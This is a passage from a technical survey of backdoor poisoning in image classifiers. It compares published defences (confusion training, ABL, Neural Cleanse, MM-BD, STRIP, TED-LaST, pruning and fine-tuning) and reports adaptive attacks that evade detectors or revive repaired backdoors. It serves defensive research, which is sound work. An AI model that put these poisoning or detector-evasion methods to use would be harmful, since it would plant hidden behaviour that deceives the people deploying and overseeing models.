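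$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{mislabelled}}}{\lambda}$$

with λ large enough for the mislabelled batch to dominate. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them.

This training destroys the network's ability to recognise real birds. But none of the clean images has a white square, so the network keeps the rule that the square means "bird". It then gets most clean images wrong but still predicts the false labels of the poisoned ones, so the defender flags every training image whose given label matches the network's prediction. In practice, CT runs for several rounds and drops the images with the highest loss after each round, which raises the share of poisoned images among those that remain.

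The confused network is useless as a classifier, so the defender discards it and trains a new model on the unflagged data. CT is therefore a pre-training defence, although the defender must control a training run to use it. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs, CT found at least 94% of the poisoned images in each of its 20 main tests.

### How well the results hold up

ABL and DBD did much worse when Wei and colleagues ran them. The table gives CIFAR-10 averages from three sets of tests, each with a different selection of attacks.

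| Who ran the tests | Poisoning rate | ABL: attack success | ABL: benign accuracy | DBD: attack success | DBD: benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10% | 7.69% | 84.76% | not tested | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 10.25% | 84.62% | 4.53% | 86.43% |
| Wei and colleagues | 5% | 42.17% | 64.09% | 59.85% | 76.57% |

The averages in the last row obscure large differences between attacks. ABL cut the attack success rate to 0.09% or less for four attacks but left it above 95% for the other three. For one of those three, the Trojan attack, the success rate was 100% and benign accuracy fell to 18.64%. Li and colleagues had reported a 3.81% success rate and 87.46% benign accuracy for an attack of the same name. DBD left Blended with a success rate of 99.99%, compared with 1.73% in the DBD paper.

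Wei and colleagues used a different network and were promoting a rival method, which had 5,000 clean images that ABL and DBD did not use. Their figures suggest that ABL and DBD are sensitive to the set-up, but don't prove that these older defences are bad.

### When the trigger looks natural

A trigger that resembles ordinary image content should be harder to separate from the real task. Li and colleagues suspected this when the Blended attack still succeeded against ABL 16.23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.59% on traffic signs. Blended's pattern can look like part of the background, and clean pictures contain similar patterns. ABL's worst result, 29.81%, was against an attack that builds its trigger by mixing features of ordinary images.

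Abbasi and colleagues note that defences that look for small or low-level oddities often fail when the trigger is an accessory, a background object or a shift in colour. They present CBD as a promising response because it tries to separate the real reasons for a label from the accidental ones, but none of the six attacks in CBD's main tests used such a trigger. On CIFAR-10, CBD did worst against WaNet, which still succeeded 4.24% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think this is because CBD's first network has trouble learning such a subtle distortion.

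An attacker may not need to put a trigger in the training images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels but none of its images. The backdoor works on 99.7% of triggered test images. During training, the mislabelled images move into the target class's region of the representation space. Because there is no added pattern for a network to learn in the first few epochs, ABL and CBD may have a much weaker signal to use.

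Even so, learning speed alone doesn't explain where ABL fails. In Li and colleagues' tests, the three attacks that the model learned most slowly succeeded less than 0.1% of the time after ABL. The model learned the Dynamic attack within two epochs, yet that attack still succeeded 18.46% of the time. Dynamic's trigger varies from picture to picture, so unlearning 500 versions may not remove the rest.

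Zhang and colleagues conceded that CBD would fail if its first network missed the backdoor. They tried to make the backdoor slower to learn by adding noise, meant to keep the loss high, to BadNets images. The attack worked on 99.62% of triggered images with no defence and on 4.31% with CBD. This is weaker evidence for CBD than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues think the noise probably lost its effect on a newly initialised network. If so, the experiment never tested a backdoor that is slow to learn.

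Some newer defences still assume a simple trigger. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* trains a very small network on the suspect data, on the assumption that the network can memorise a simple trigger but will do badly on clean images.

### When there is little poison, or none

The loss on poisoned images also falls more slowly when there are fewer of them. ABL still worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, where six attacks had success rates between 0% and 13.36%. At that rate, 500 images are poisoned, which is exactly the number ABL isolates. Li and colleagues did not report ABL's results at lower rates, although they found that four of six attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time without the defence when only 0.5% of images were poisoned.

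If fewer than 1% of the training images are poisoned, some of the images ABL isolates must be clean. In the BadNets attack with 150 poisoned images, for example, at least 350 of the 500 isolated images would be clean, and ABL's last stage would train the model to get them wrong. A defender could isolate fewer images but has no way of knowing how many are poisoned. CT's repeated rounds are one way to address this problem, because they concentrate the poisoned images, however few there are.

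DBD can also remove the labels of clean images. An unusual but correctly labelled picture, such as a bird photographed from behind, may be far from other birds in feature space and have a high loss, so DBD would remove its label. This hurts most for kinds of image that have few labelled examples. CT also wrongly flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of the traffic signs when neither dataset contained poison.

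Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, update the split between clean and suspect data throughout training, so an early mistake can be corrected later. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that defenders should identify and strengthen the clean elements rather than try to characterise poison, since assumptions about poison may not hold for unknown attacks.

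### What the defender pays

A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to accept the cost of the defence either way. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training on clean data:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Traffic-sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.14% | 97.74% |
| ABL | 88.49% | 96.47% |
| DBD | 88.63% | 96.45% |
| CBD | 88.95% | 96.54% |

Each defence raises the error rate on the traffic signs from 2.26% to about 3.5%, so the model makes about 50% more errors. Whether a defence is worth the extra errors depends on how likely an attack is.

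The defender must also control the training run, and for PDB the inputs to the finished model as well.

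## How can a finished model, or the inputs it receives, be checked for a backdoor?

Someone who downloads a trained model usually has its weights and some clean images, but not the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try one by one. Most detectors therefore use the weights to search for something that behaves like a trigger, a technique called trigger inversion.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

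*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the search that most later detectors build on. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to one class. Making a model classify any truck, frog or ship as a bird normally requires changing a large part of the picture. But if the model has learned that a small white square means "bird", changing the pixels under the square is enough. One class in a backdoored model should therefore require a much smaller change than the others to make the model choose it.

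The method describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ of colours and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For each class t, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

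over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t. The second adds up the values in the mask, which is roughly the number of pixels it replaces. The algorithm adjusts λ as it goes, so that the result works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The defender now has one mask size for each class and looks for an unusually small one. Take a model with ten classes and these mask sizes, in pixels:

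12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80, 85

The median is 71. The distances from the median are 59, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 14, and the median of those distances is 7. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class with mask size s is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where the constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The 12-pixel mask has an index of 59/10.4, or 5.7, and the 60-pixel mask has an index of 1.1. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, which in this example means any mask under about 50 pixels.

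Wang and colleagues tried this method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In a traffic-sign model with a 16-pixel trigger, the search found a mask of 14.71 pixels in the same place. In two face-recognition models, it found triggers less than a sixth the size of the real ones, in a different part of the picture. So a search can expose a backdoor without revealing the trigger that the attacker plans to use.

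Wang and colleagues measured some weaknesses in their own method. It runs a separate search for each class, which took 5.2 hours for a model that recognises 1,283 people, or 1.3 hours with a short cut that abandons unpromising classes early. It also misses large triggers. On traffic signs, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, brought the index below the threshold. In the ten-class example, a backdoor that needed a 52-pixel mask would have an index of 1.8 and go undetected. The method is also less reliable when an attacker plants backdoors for many classes at once, because small masks are then no longer unusual. With more than 8 of 43 traffic signs as targets, the index could not reliably identify them, although their masks were still smaller than those of the other classes.

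TABOR, an early successor, also penalizes inverted triggers that are too large or contain stray pixels, but it still looks for a fixed pattern of pixels.

### Triggers that no single mask can copy

Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask and pattern that trigger the backdoor in any image, but neither WaNet nor an input-aware attack uses one. WaNet bends the image, so the change to each pixel depends on what the image shows. It can also train the model not to respond to inexact copies of its distortion, so a search that comes close may still find nothing. An input-aware attack uses a second network to make a different trigger for every image, and a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. Both are supply-chain attacks, because the attacker has to control the training.

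*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on CIFAR-10 models with three network designs. Neural Cleanse, one of the six, flagged 56 of 60 models backdoored with a BadNets patch, 34 of 60 with WaNet and none of 60 with the input-aware attack.

### Dropping the fixed pattern

A backdoored model gives the same answer for any picture with the trigger, so the trigger has to produce much the same signal inside the model, however it changes the picture. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for this signal in CIFAR-10 models with six different backdoors. In each model, most triggered images produced similar values on a small group of neurons in the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that turn an image into its representation.

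Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for both that group of neurons and a small network that alters images to produce the signal. The altered images must look like the originals, the signal must vary little from image to image, and the group must be small. The method flags the model if imposing the signal on the representations of clean images sends more than 80% of them to one class. Its detection accuracy averaged 93% in tests with four data sets and seven attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) similarly says that searches over pixels find candidate triggers quickly, while searches over representations can handle more complex ones.

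The same group's next detector keeps the mask and pattern but applies them to a different version of the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered image as

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

where φ converts the picture into another form, φ⁻¹ converts it back, and t is now the pattern. If φ does nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With other choices of φ, it can also describe photo filters, warping, or a reduction in the number of colour shades. Unicorn learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks during the search. Across eight attacks, the triggers it found worked on 95.60% of images on average. That figure measures how well the triggers work, and doesn't tell a defender how often Unicorn would flag a clean model.

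A search with more freedom is more likely to find something that fools a clean model too. When Xu and colleagues ran Unicorn with its default settings, it found a working trigger in every model, clean or not. FeatureRE's default limits were so tight that it missed even BadNets. They adjusted both detectors before the main tests, but a defender with a single suspect model may have no known clean and backdoored models to adjust a detector on.

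### Dropping the search class by class

BTI-DBF doesn't have to guess the target class. It divides a representation r into a part that supports correct answers and a part that leads to wrong ones, by solving

$$\min_m\; \ell\big(h(r\odot m),\,y\big) - \ell\big(h(r\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

where h is the model's last layer, y is the true label and the mask m now covers the representation instead of the picture. It then trains a generator that alters images so as to change the second part and leave the first alone.

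Xu and colleagues found that the formula lets a mask score well by keeping everything, which leaves no second part to examine. They added a penalty on the size of the mask. On one network design, this raised the number of BadNets models flagged from 5 to 18 out of 20, and the number of Blended models flagged from none to all 20.

Their own detector, BAN, disturbs the weights instead of the input. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1+δ, with δ limited to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and chooses the changes that most increase the loss on clean images. In a clean model, the errors spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, the disturbance tends to activate the shortcut, so the errors concentrate in the target class. BAN strengthens this effect with a mask like the one in the repaired BTI-DBF, and flags a model if its wrong answers concentrate in one class. In a test on a small, simple network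 with 5,000 images, the clean model assigned 419 images to the target class and the backdoored model assigned 3,607.

Each row shows how many models a detector flagged, out of 60 per column. The BTI-DBF row is for the repaired version. BppAttack's trigger is a reduction in colour shades.

| Detector | Clean (false alarms) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
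| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| Unicorn | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF recovered most of the models that Neural Cleanse missed, but they did worse on the BadNets patch and raised false alarms. Xu and colleagues think this is because a patch leaves a weaker mark in the model's representations. When a model could use only the features that the mask assigned to the backdoor, they measured a loss of 0.26 for BadNets and between 2.25 and 2.80 for the three attacks on the right of the table, whose triggers leave a stronger mark.

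BAN has by far the best results in the table, but they come from the paper that introduced it. The same group later designed an attack, Grond, to weaken the evidence that a backdoor leaves in a model's weights. Grond's detection rates belong with those from the other attack papers.

### Looking for an overconfident class

*MM-BD* doesn't reconstruct a trigger at all and needs no clean images. For each class c, it starts from random pixels and adjusts them to make the margin

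$$g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)$$

as large as possible, where g stands for the model's class scores. The resulting picture needn't look like anything. In a backdoored model, the target class tends to reach a much larger margin than the others, because the model has seen the same trigger many times and learned it too well.

A simplified case shows why the margin might grow. Let the scores be linear in the pixels, and let the correct class lead by at least τ on every training image. The training data contains a truck x and a copy of it with the trigger v and the label "bird". Then

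$$g_{\text{truck}}(x)-g_{\text{bird}}(x)\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad g_{\text{bird}}(x+v)-g_{\text{truck}}(x+v)\ge\tau$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

$$g_{\text{bird}}(v)-g_{\text{truck}}(v)\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for a truck and then put the target class ahead by the usual margin, so it needs twice that margin. Real networks aren't linear, so this example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove that the method works.

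To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a distribution H to the margins of the other K−1 classes and calculates

$$p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

It flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent accounts for how the largest of many margins will be fairly large by chance. Neural Cleanse does not correct for this. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would have masks more than two deviations below the median, and about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one such class.

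In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected all ten WaNet models and eight of ten input-aware ones. Against simpler triggers, its detection rate ranged from 77% to 100%, depending on the attack. The paper also reports how often each detector flagged clean models:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 43% | 47% | 70% | 33% |
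| TABOR | 30% | 57% | 60% | 43% |
| MM-BD | 13% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The first two rows differ sharply from the results of Xu and colleagues, where Neural Cleanse and TABOR raised no false alarms on 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. One difference is that Xu and colleagues gave both detectors 500 clean images, while the MM-BD tests gave them 100 on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other data sets. A mask that has to change the model's prediction on only a few images can be small by chance, so a shortage of images may explain many of these false alarms. If so, Neural Cleanse is much less useful to someone who has downloaded a model and has only a few clean images.

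Running several detectors together doesn't solve the problem. The MM-BD experiments combined two rival detectors, flagging a model if either one did. The combination detected more attacks but also flagged a third of clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 7% and 23% for the two separately. A stricter threshold for MM-BD removed its false alarms on CIFAR-10 but reduced its detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. This trade-off matters more to someone who scans thousands of models.

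MM-BD doesn't assume a particular trigger, but it assumes that a few classes stand out from the rest. If every class is a target, the method has no normal classes for comparison. It can also wrongly flag a clean model if the model's training data contained far more examples of one class than of the others. Weak backdoors are also harder to detect. MM-BD found one of ten clean-label backdoors when the attack success rate was 11%, and all ten when it was 94%.

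An attacker who knows about the test and controls the training can also reduce the target class's margin while raising the other classes' margins. One model trained this way passed the test with p = 0.34, an attack success rate of 96.04% and a benign accuracy of 88.75%. Each extra pass through the data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training. That is slow for a small image classifier, but it probably wouldn't deter a determined attacker.

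MM-BD also worked on spoken commands, correctly classifying all ten clean and all ten backdoored models. Text is harder to handle because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts, and checks for language models mostly use other methods.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

A source-specific backdoor might make a model label trucks as birds but still label frogs and ships correctly. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on every kind of image, so it could miss this kind of backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggested searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, and this succeeded on the one digit-reading model they tried.

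*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a detector that examines every pair of source and target classes. For each pair, it searches for the smallest change that, when added to the pixels, moves most images from the source class to the target class. This takes 90 searches for the 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for 43 classes of traffic signs.

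In the MM-BD tests, this detector found at least 93% of single-source backdoors with a faint chessboard pattern or a one-pixel trigger, but at most 23% of those with a patch. It also wrongly flagged 23% of clean models. It works without the assumption about source classes, but it requires the trigger to be a small addition to the picture.

Limiting a backdoor to one source class may not hide it from Neural Cleanse. The MM-BD paper argues that this should hide it, but its results don't show a consistent effect. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 93.3% of single-source BadNets models and 96.7% of those where the trigger worked on every other class. For a plain coloured patch, it detected 90.0% of the single-source models and 76.7% of the others. A likely reason is that the model also learns to respond to the trigger on classes the attacker didn't choose. Xiang and colleagues had observed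 such "collateral damage".

An attack that prevents this spillover is harder to find. SSDT's triggers also vary from image to image, but they work only on images from a chosen class. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 SSDT models that Xu and colleagues tested. They report that BAN resisted the attack. They suggest that disturbing the weights helps because the model represents SSDT's triggered images much like clean ones.

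### Screening the inputs

A defender can also wait until the model is in use and look for triggers in the inputs. STRIP overlays each incoming picture with a series of random clean ones and checks how much the model's answers vary. It measures the variation by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the probability of class c. If the probability is spread evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If the model is certain of one class, it is 0. A picture of a truck mixed with a frog or a ship can get all sorts of answers. If the truck carries a white square that survives the mixing, the answer stays "bird", so STRIP treats low entropy as a warning.

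SCALE-UP, a method from 2023, makes several copies of an input image, multiplies the pixel values of each by a different factor, and flags the image if most copies keep the original's label. A truck becomes unrecognisable as its pixels reach maximum brightness, but a trigger such as a white square stays white. The method needs only the labels the model predicts, so a customer of an online service can use it.

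These tests assume that the trigger still works after a change that damages the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues note that STRIP fails when the trigger lies near the centre of the image or overlaps the main object. Input-aware triggers can also bypass STRIP, because each is made for one image and STRIP's overlay changes that image.

TED follows an input through the network instead. At each layer, it ranks a set of clean images by how close they are to the input, and records the rank of the nearest image from the predicted class. For a clean image of a bird, the ranks over four layers might be 3, 2, 1 and 1. If a trigger makes the model classify a truck as a bird, the image is still close to other trucks in the early layers, so its ranks might be 60, 45, 20 and 1. The changes from layer to layer add up to 2 for the bird and 59 for the truck.

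Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks could blur this difference. TED compares an input with the normal behaviour of all classes together, so a triggered image can pass if its path resembles that of any class. Their defence, *TED-LaST*, compares the input only with clean images from the predicted class and gives more weight to the layers that best separate that class from the others.

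Mo and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged inputs that really had a trigger) and F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of triggered inputs caught. The second share follows from these two figures, and for CIFAR-10 it works out as follows:

| Attack | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Source-specific patch | 5% | 92% | 97% |
| Adap-Blend | 4% | 57% | 93% |
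| Adap-Patch | 1% | 70% | 91% |

STRIP did no better than chance on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to weaken latent separability. It flagged about 5% of clean inputs and a smaller share of triggered ones. Some of its other scores are erratic. It caught about 95% of triggered inputs in a variant of the source-specific attack that should have been harder to detect, so a single cell of this table may reflect one trained model more than a type of attack.

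On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST scored lowest against a combination of tricks that Mo and colleagues put together themselves, catching about 80% of triggered inputs. All these attacks work through the training data. An attacker who controls the training process could also try to suppress the changes in rank directly, much as the adaptive attack on MM-BD suppresses the margin.

Mo and colleagues set the threshold so that TED-LaST would flag 5% of clean inputs, a rate they consider acceptable in practice. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, this rate produces about 500 false alarms for each real one. Screening also delays every answer. TED-LaST needs 200 clean images per class and the output of the network's convolutional and linear layers, so a customer who sees only the model's answers can't use it.

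## Can a backdoor be removed without first being found?

A defender who doesn't trust any of these tests can repair the model without them. Wu and colleagues divide repairs into those that change the network's structure, mostly by pruning neurons, and those that retrain its weights. Pruning a neuron means setting its incoming weights to zero, so it no longer responds to the picture.

The case for pruning goes back to BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues noticed that images containing the trigger activated neurons that stayed inactive on ordinary images. If a backdoor depends on a few such neurons, pruning them should disable it and leave the rest of the model intact.

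### Measuring a neuron's response to the trigger

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined a measure of this response, the trigger-activated change or TAC. It is the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger appears:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{\lVert F_k(x_1)-F_k(T(x_1))\rVert + \cdots + \lVert F_k(x_n)-F_k(T(x_n))\rVert}{n}$$

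Here F_k(x) is the output of neuron k for image x, and T adds the trigger. (In an image network, the "neuron" is usually a channel, the output of one filter applied all over the picture.)

A defender can't calculate TAC without the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves use it to check whether a defence picks the right neurons.

The weights alone do show how strongly a neuron could respond to some change in the picture. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Its exact value is hard to compute for a neuron deep in a network, but Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound, the UCLC:

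$$\text{UCLC}_k = \lVert w_k\rVert \times \sigma(W_1)\times\cdots\times\sigma(W_{l-1})$$

The first factor is the norm of the neuron's weight vector. Each σ is the most that one earlier layer can amplify a change in its input.

Take a picture of four pixels and a trigger that raises the last pixel from 0 to 1. Three neurons in the first layer might look like this:

| Neuron | Weights | TAC | UCLC |
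|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |

Together the three can enlarge a change by a factor of at most 4.06, so a second-layer neuron whose weights have length 2 has a UCLC of 8.1. Neuron B is the backdoor neuron, and both measures distinguish it from A. But C has the same UCLC as B and doesn't respond to the trigger, so pruning it would reduce accuracy without weakening the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two measures in a network with a BadNets backdoor, which suggests that neurons like C are not too common.

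### Pruning

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) first ran clean inputs through a backdoored network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activity, and pruned from the least active upwards until accuracy had fallen by 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone.

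A supply-chain attacker can respond to pruning by confining the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also use and leaving the dormant neurons as decoys. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the face-recognition network, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy had dropped below 23%.

Fine-tuning, which here means continuing the training on clean data, leaves in place the dormant neurons that pruning removes. Clean inputs don't activate these neurons, so training on them provides no signal to change the neurons' weights. Fine-Pruning therefore combines the two methods, pruning the dormant neurons and using fine-tuning to alter the ones that clean and triggered inputs share. The table gives attack success rates.

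| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits, with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

On the face-recognition network, each repair reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. The traffic-sign attack is harder to defeat because any wrong answer counts as a success.

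Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturbed each neuron's weights and bias, much as the detector BAN does, and found that backdoored networks failed under smaller perturbations than clean ones. A slight boost can activate a dormant backdoor neuron without any trigger.

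ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m}\;\Big[\alpha\,L(m,\,1) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\,L(m+\delta,\;1+\xi)\Big]$$

where L(a, b) is the loss on clean images after multiplying every neuron's weights by a and its bias by b. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second makes it withstand the worst small disturbance. ANP then prunes the neurons whose masks end up below a threshold.

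Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) fits values for neurons rather than for individual weights. The tested network has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images are enough. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2%, while benign accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-Pruning with the same images left a success rate of 21.3%.

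Zheng and colleagues' method, CLP, needs no data. It prunes any neuron whose UCLC is more than u standard deviations above the mean for its layer, with u set to 3 on CIFAR-10. If 63 neurons in a layer of 64 have a UCLC of 1 and the last has a UCLC of 4, the mean is 1.05, the standard deviation is 0.37 and the threshold is 2.16, so CLP prunes only the last one. The procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks, it cut the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, and benign accuracy fell by 0.67 points.

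The best value of u varies with the network, and was about 9 for one older design. CLP also depends on the backdoor neurons standing out within their layer, and Xu and colleagues designed Grond to make them stand out less.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP, 2023) makes the model unlearn its ordinary task on a few clean images, then works out which neurons matter for restoring that task and prunes the ones that matter least. Like confusion training, it relies on the fact that a model can lose its ordinary abilities and keep its backdoor. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) found that RNP picked out many of the neurons with the highest TAC on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but few on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

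### Retraining

Plain fine-tuning can work if the steps are large enough. With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang reduced the average attack success rate to 12.4%, while accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Doubling the step size reduced the rate to 3.0% but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, because larger steps also undo more of the model's useful learning.

Other retraining methods try to direct the change at the backdoor:

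- NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in the picture a layer responds most.
- I-BAU searches for a single small change that causes errors when added to many clean images. It trains the model to give the right labels despite that change, then searches again.
- FT-SAM looks for weights θ at which the loss stays low even after the worst small disturbance e, by minimising the maximum of L(θ + e). The purpose is to suppress the weights on which the backdoor depends.
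- FST pushes the last layer's weights away from their original values during fine-tuning, which forces the earlier layers to change their representations too.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST against four attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 2.9% with I-BAU, 3.0% with FT-SAM and 0.7% with FST. Benign accuracy fell from 94.6% to between 93.1% and 94.0%.

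The evidence for NAD is less clear. Zheng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, and for four of their seven attacks, the success rate after NAD was between 0.44% and 5.76%. For the other three, their table lists the same accuracy and attack success rates for NAD as for ANP, which looks like a copying error. On Tiny ImageNet, with 1,000 clean images, attack success rates after NAD ranged from 0.85% to 95.05%.

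### The same repairs in other hands

Iwahana and colleagues reran six of these methods against six attacks, using a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. The table gives averages.

| Method | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.71% | 93.73% | 98.95% |
| Fine-Pruning | 19.57% | 93.48% | 65.36% |
| ANP | 49.34% | 89.88% | 59.39% |
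| CLP | 29.33% | 75.73% | 51.96% |
| RNP | 62.65% | 93.56% | 14.45% |
| FT-SAM | 2.02% | 92.86% | 34.09% |
| FST | 39.93% | 93.44% | 35.53% |

ANP and CLP did far worse than in their own papers, even though ANP had about five times as many clean images. Different settings probably explain much of the gap. Iwahana and colleagues fixed ANP's pruning threshold for each data set. Min and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the best result, an average attack success rate of 1.5%. A defender can't choose a threshold that way, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

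The rerun may also underestimate Fine-Pruning, because Iwahana and colleagues pruned 20% of the neurons, and Liu and colleagues had found that a backdoor can survive until more than two-thirds of a layer's neurons are pruned.

A good part of CLP's poor average comes from its result on one attack, WaNet. After pruning, the WaNet model had a benign accuracy of 10.23% and an attack success rate of 100%. A model that assigns every image to the target class would score about the same, so the pruning had probably wrecked the whole model. Zheng and colleagues had reported a benign accuracy of 94.06% and an attack success rate of 0.56% for an attack also called WaNet.

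FT-SAM was the most reliable of the six on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it left a BadNets backdoor working 100% of the time.

### How quickly a repaired model relearns

A low attack success rate after a repair means that the trigger has stopped working, but the model's weights may still be close to ones for which it works. Min and colleagues tested this by retraining repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images. Five of these images were poisoned for BadNets, one for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack and ten for SSBA, which makes a different faint trigger for each image. The rest were clean. The table shows averages over the four attacks.

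| Model | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF's triggers | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row never had the backdoor and learned almost nothing from so few poisoned images, so the repaired models must have kept something of the backdoor. The margin is not large, though. Min and colleagues note that ten BadNets images instead of five would have taught a clean model the backdoor too.

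The last row is an ideal repair that no real defender could carry out. It fine-tunes the model on images that carry the attacker's own trigger and their correct labels. To see why it lasts, Min and colleagues examined models on the straight line between the backdoored weights θ₀ and the repaired weights θ₁:

$$(1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1$$

With the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the ideal repair, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored share exceeded about 80%. The ordinary repairs had stopped at the first weights where the trigger failed, which were still close to those of the backdoored model.

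Someone who repairs a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on data from the internet could therefore bring the backdoor back, if the attacker can slip a few images into that data. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without altering the repaired model, by adding a second faint pattern to triggered images, which raised attack success by an average of 66.13 percentage points. The attacker needs the repaired model's weights, because calculating the pattern involves retraining that model, although Min and colleagues describe the method as needing only queries. Patterns calculated for one repair had an average success rate of 32.1% against the other repairs.

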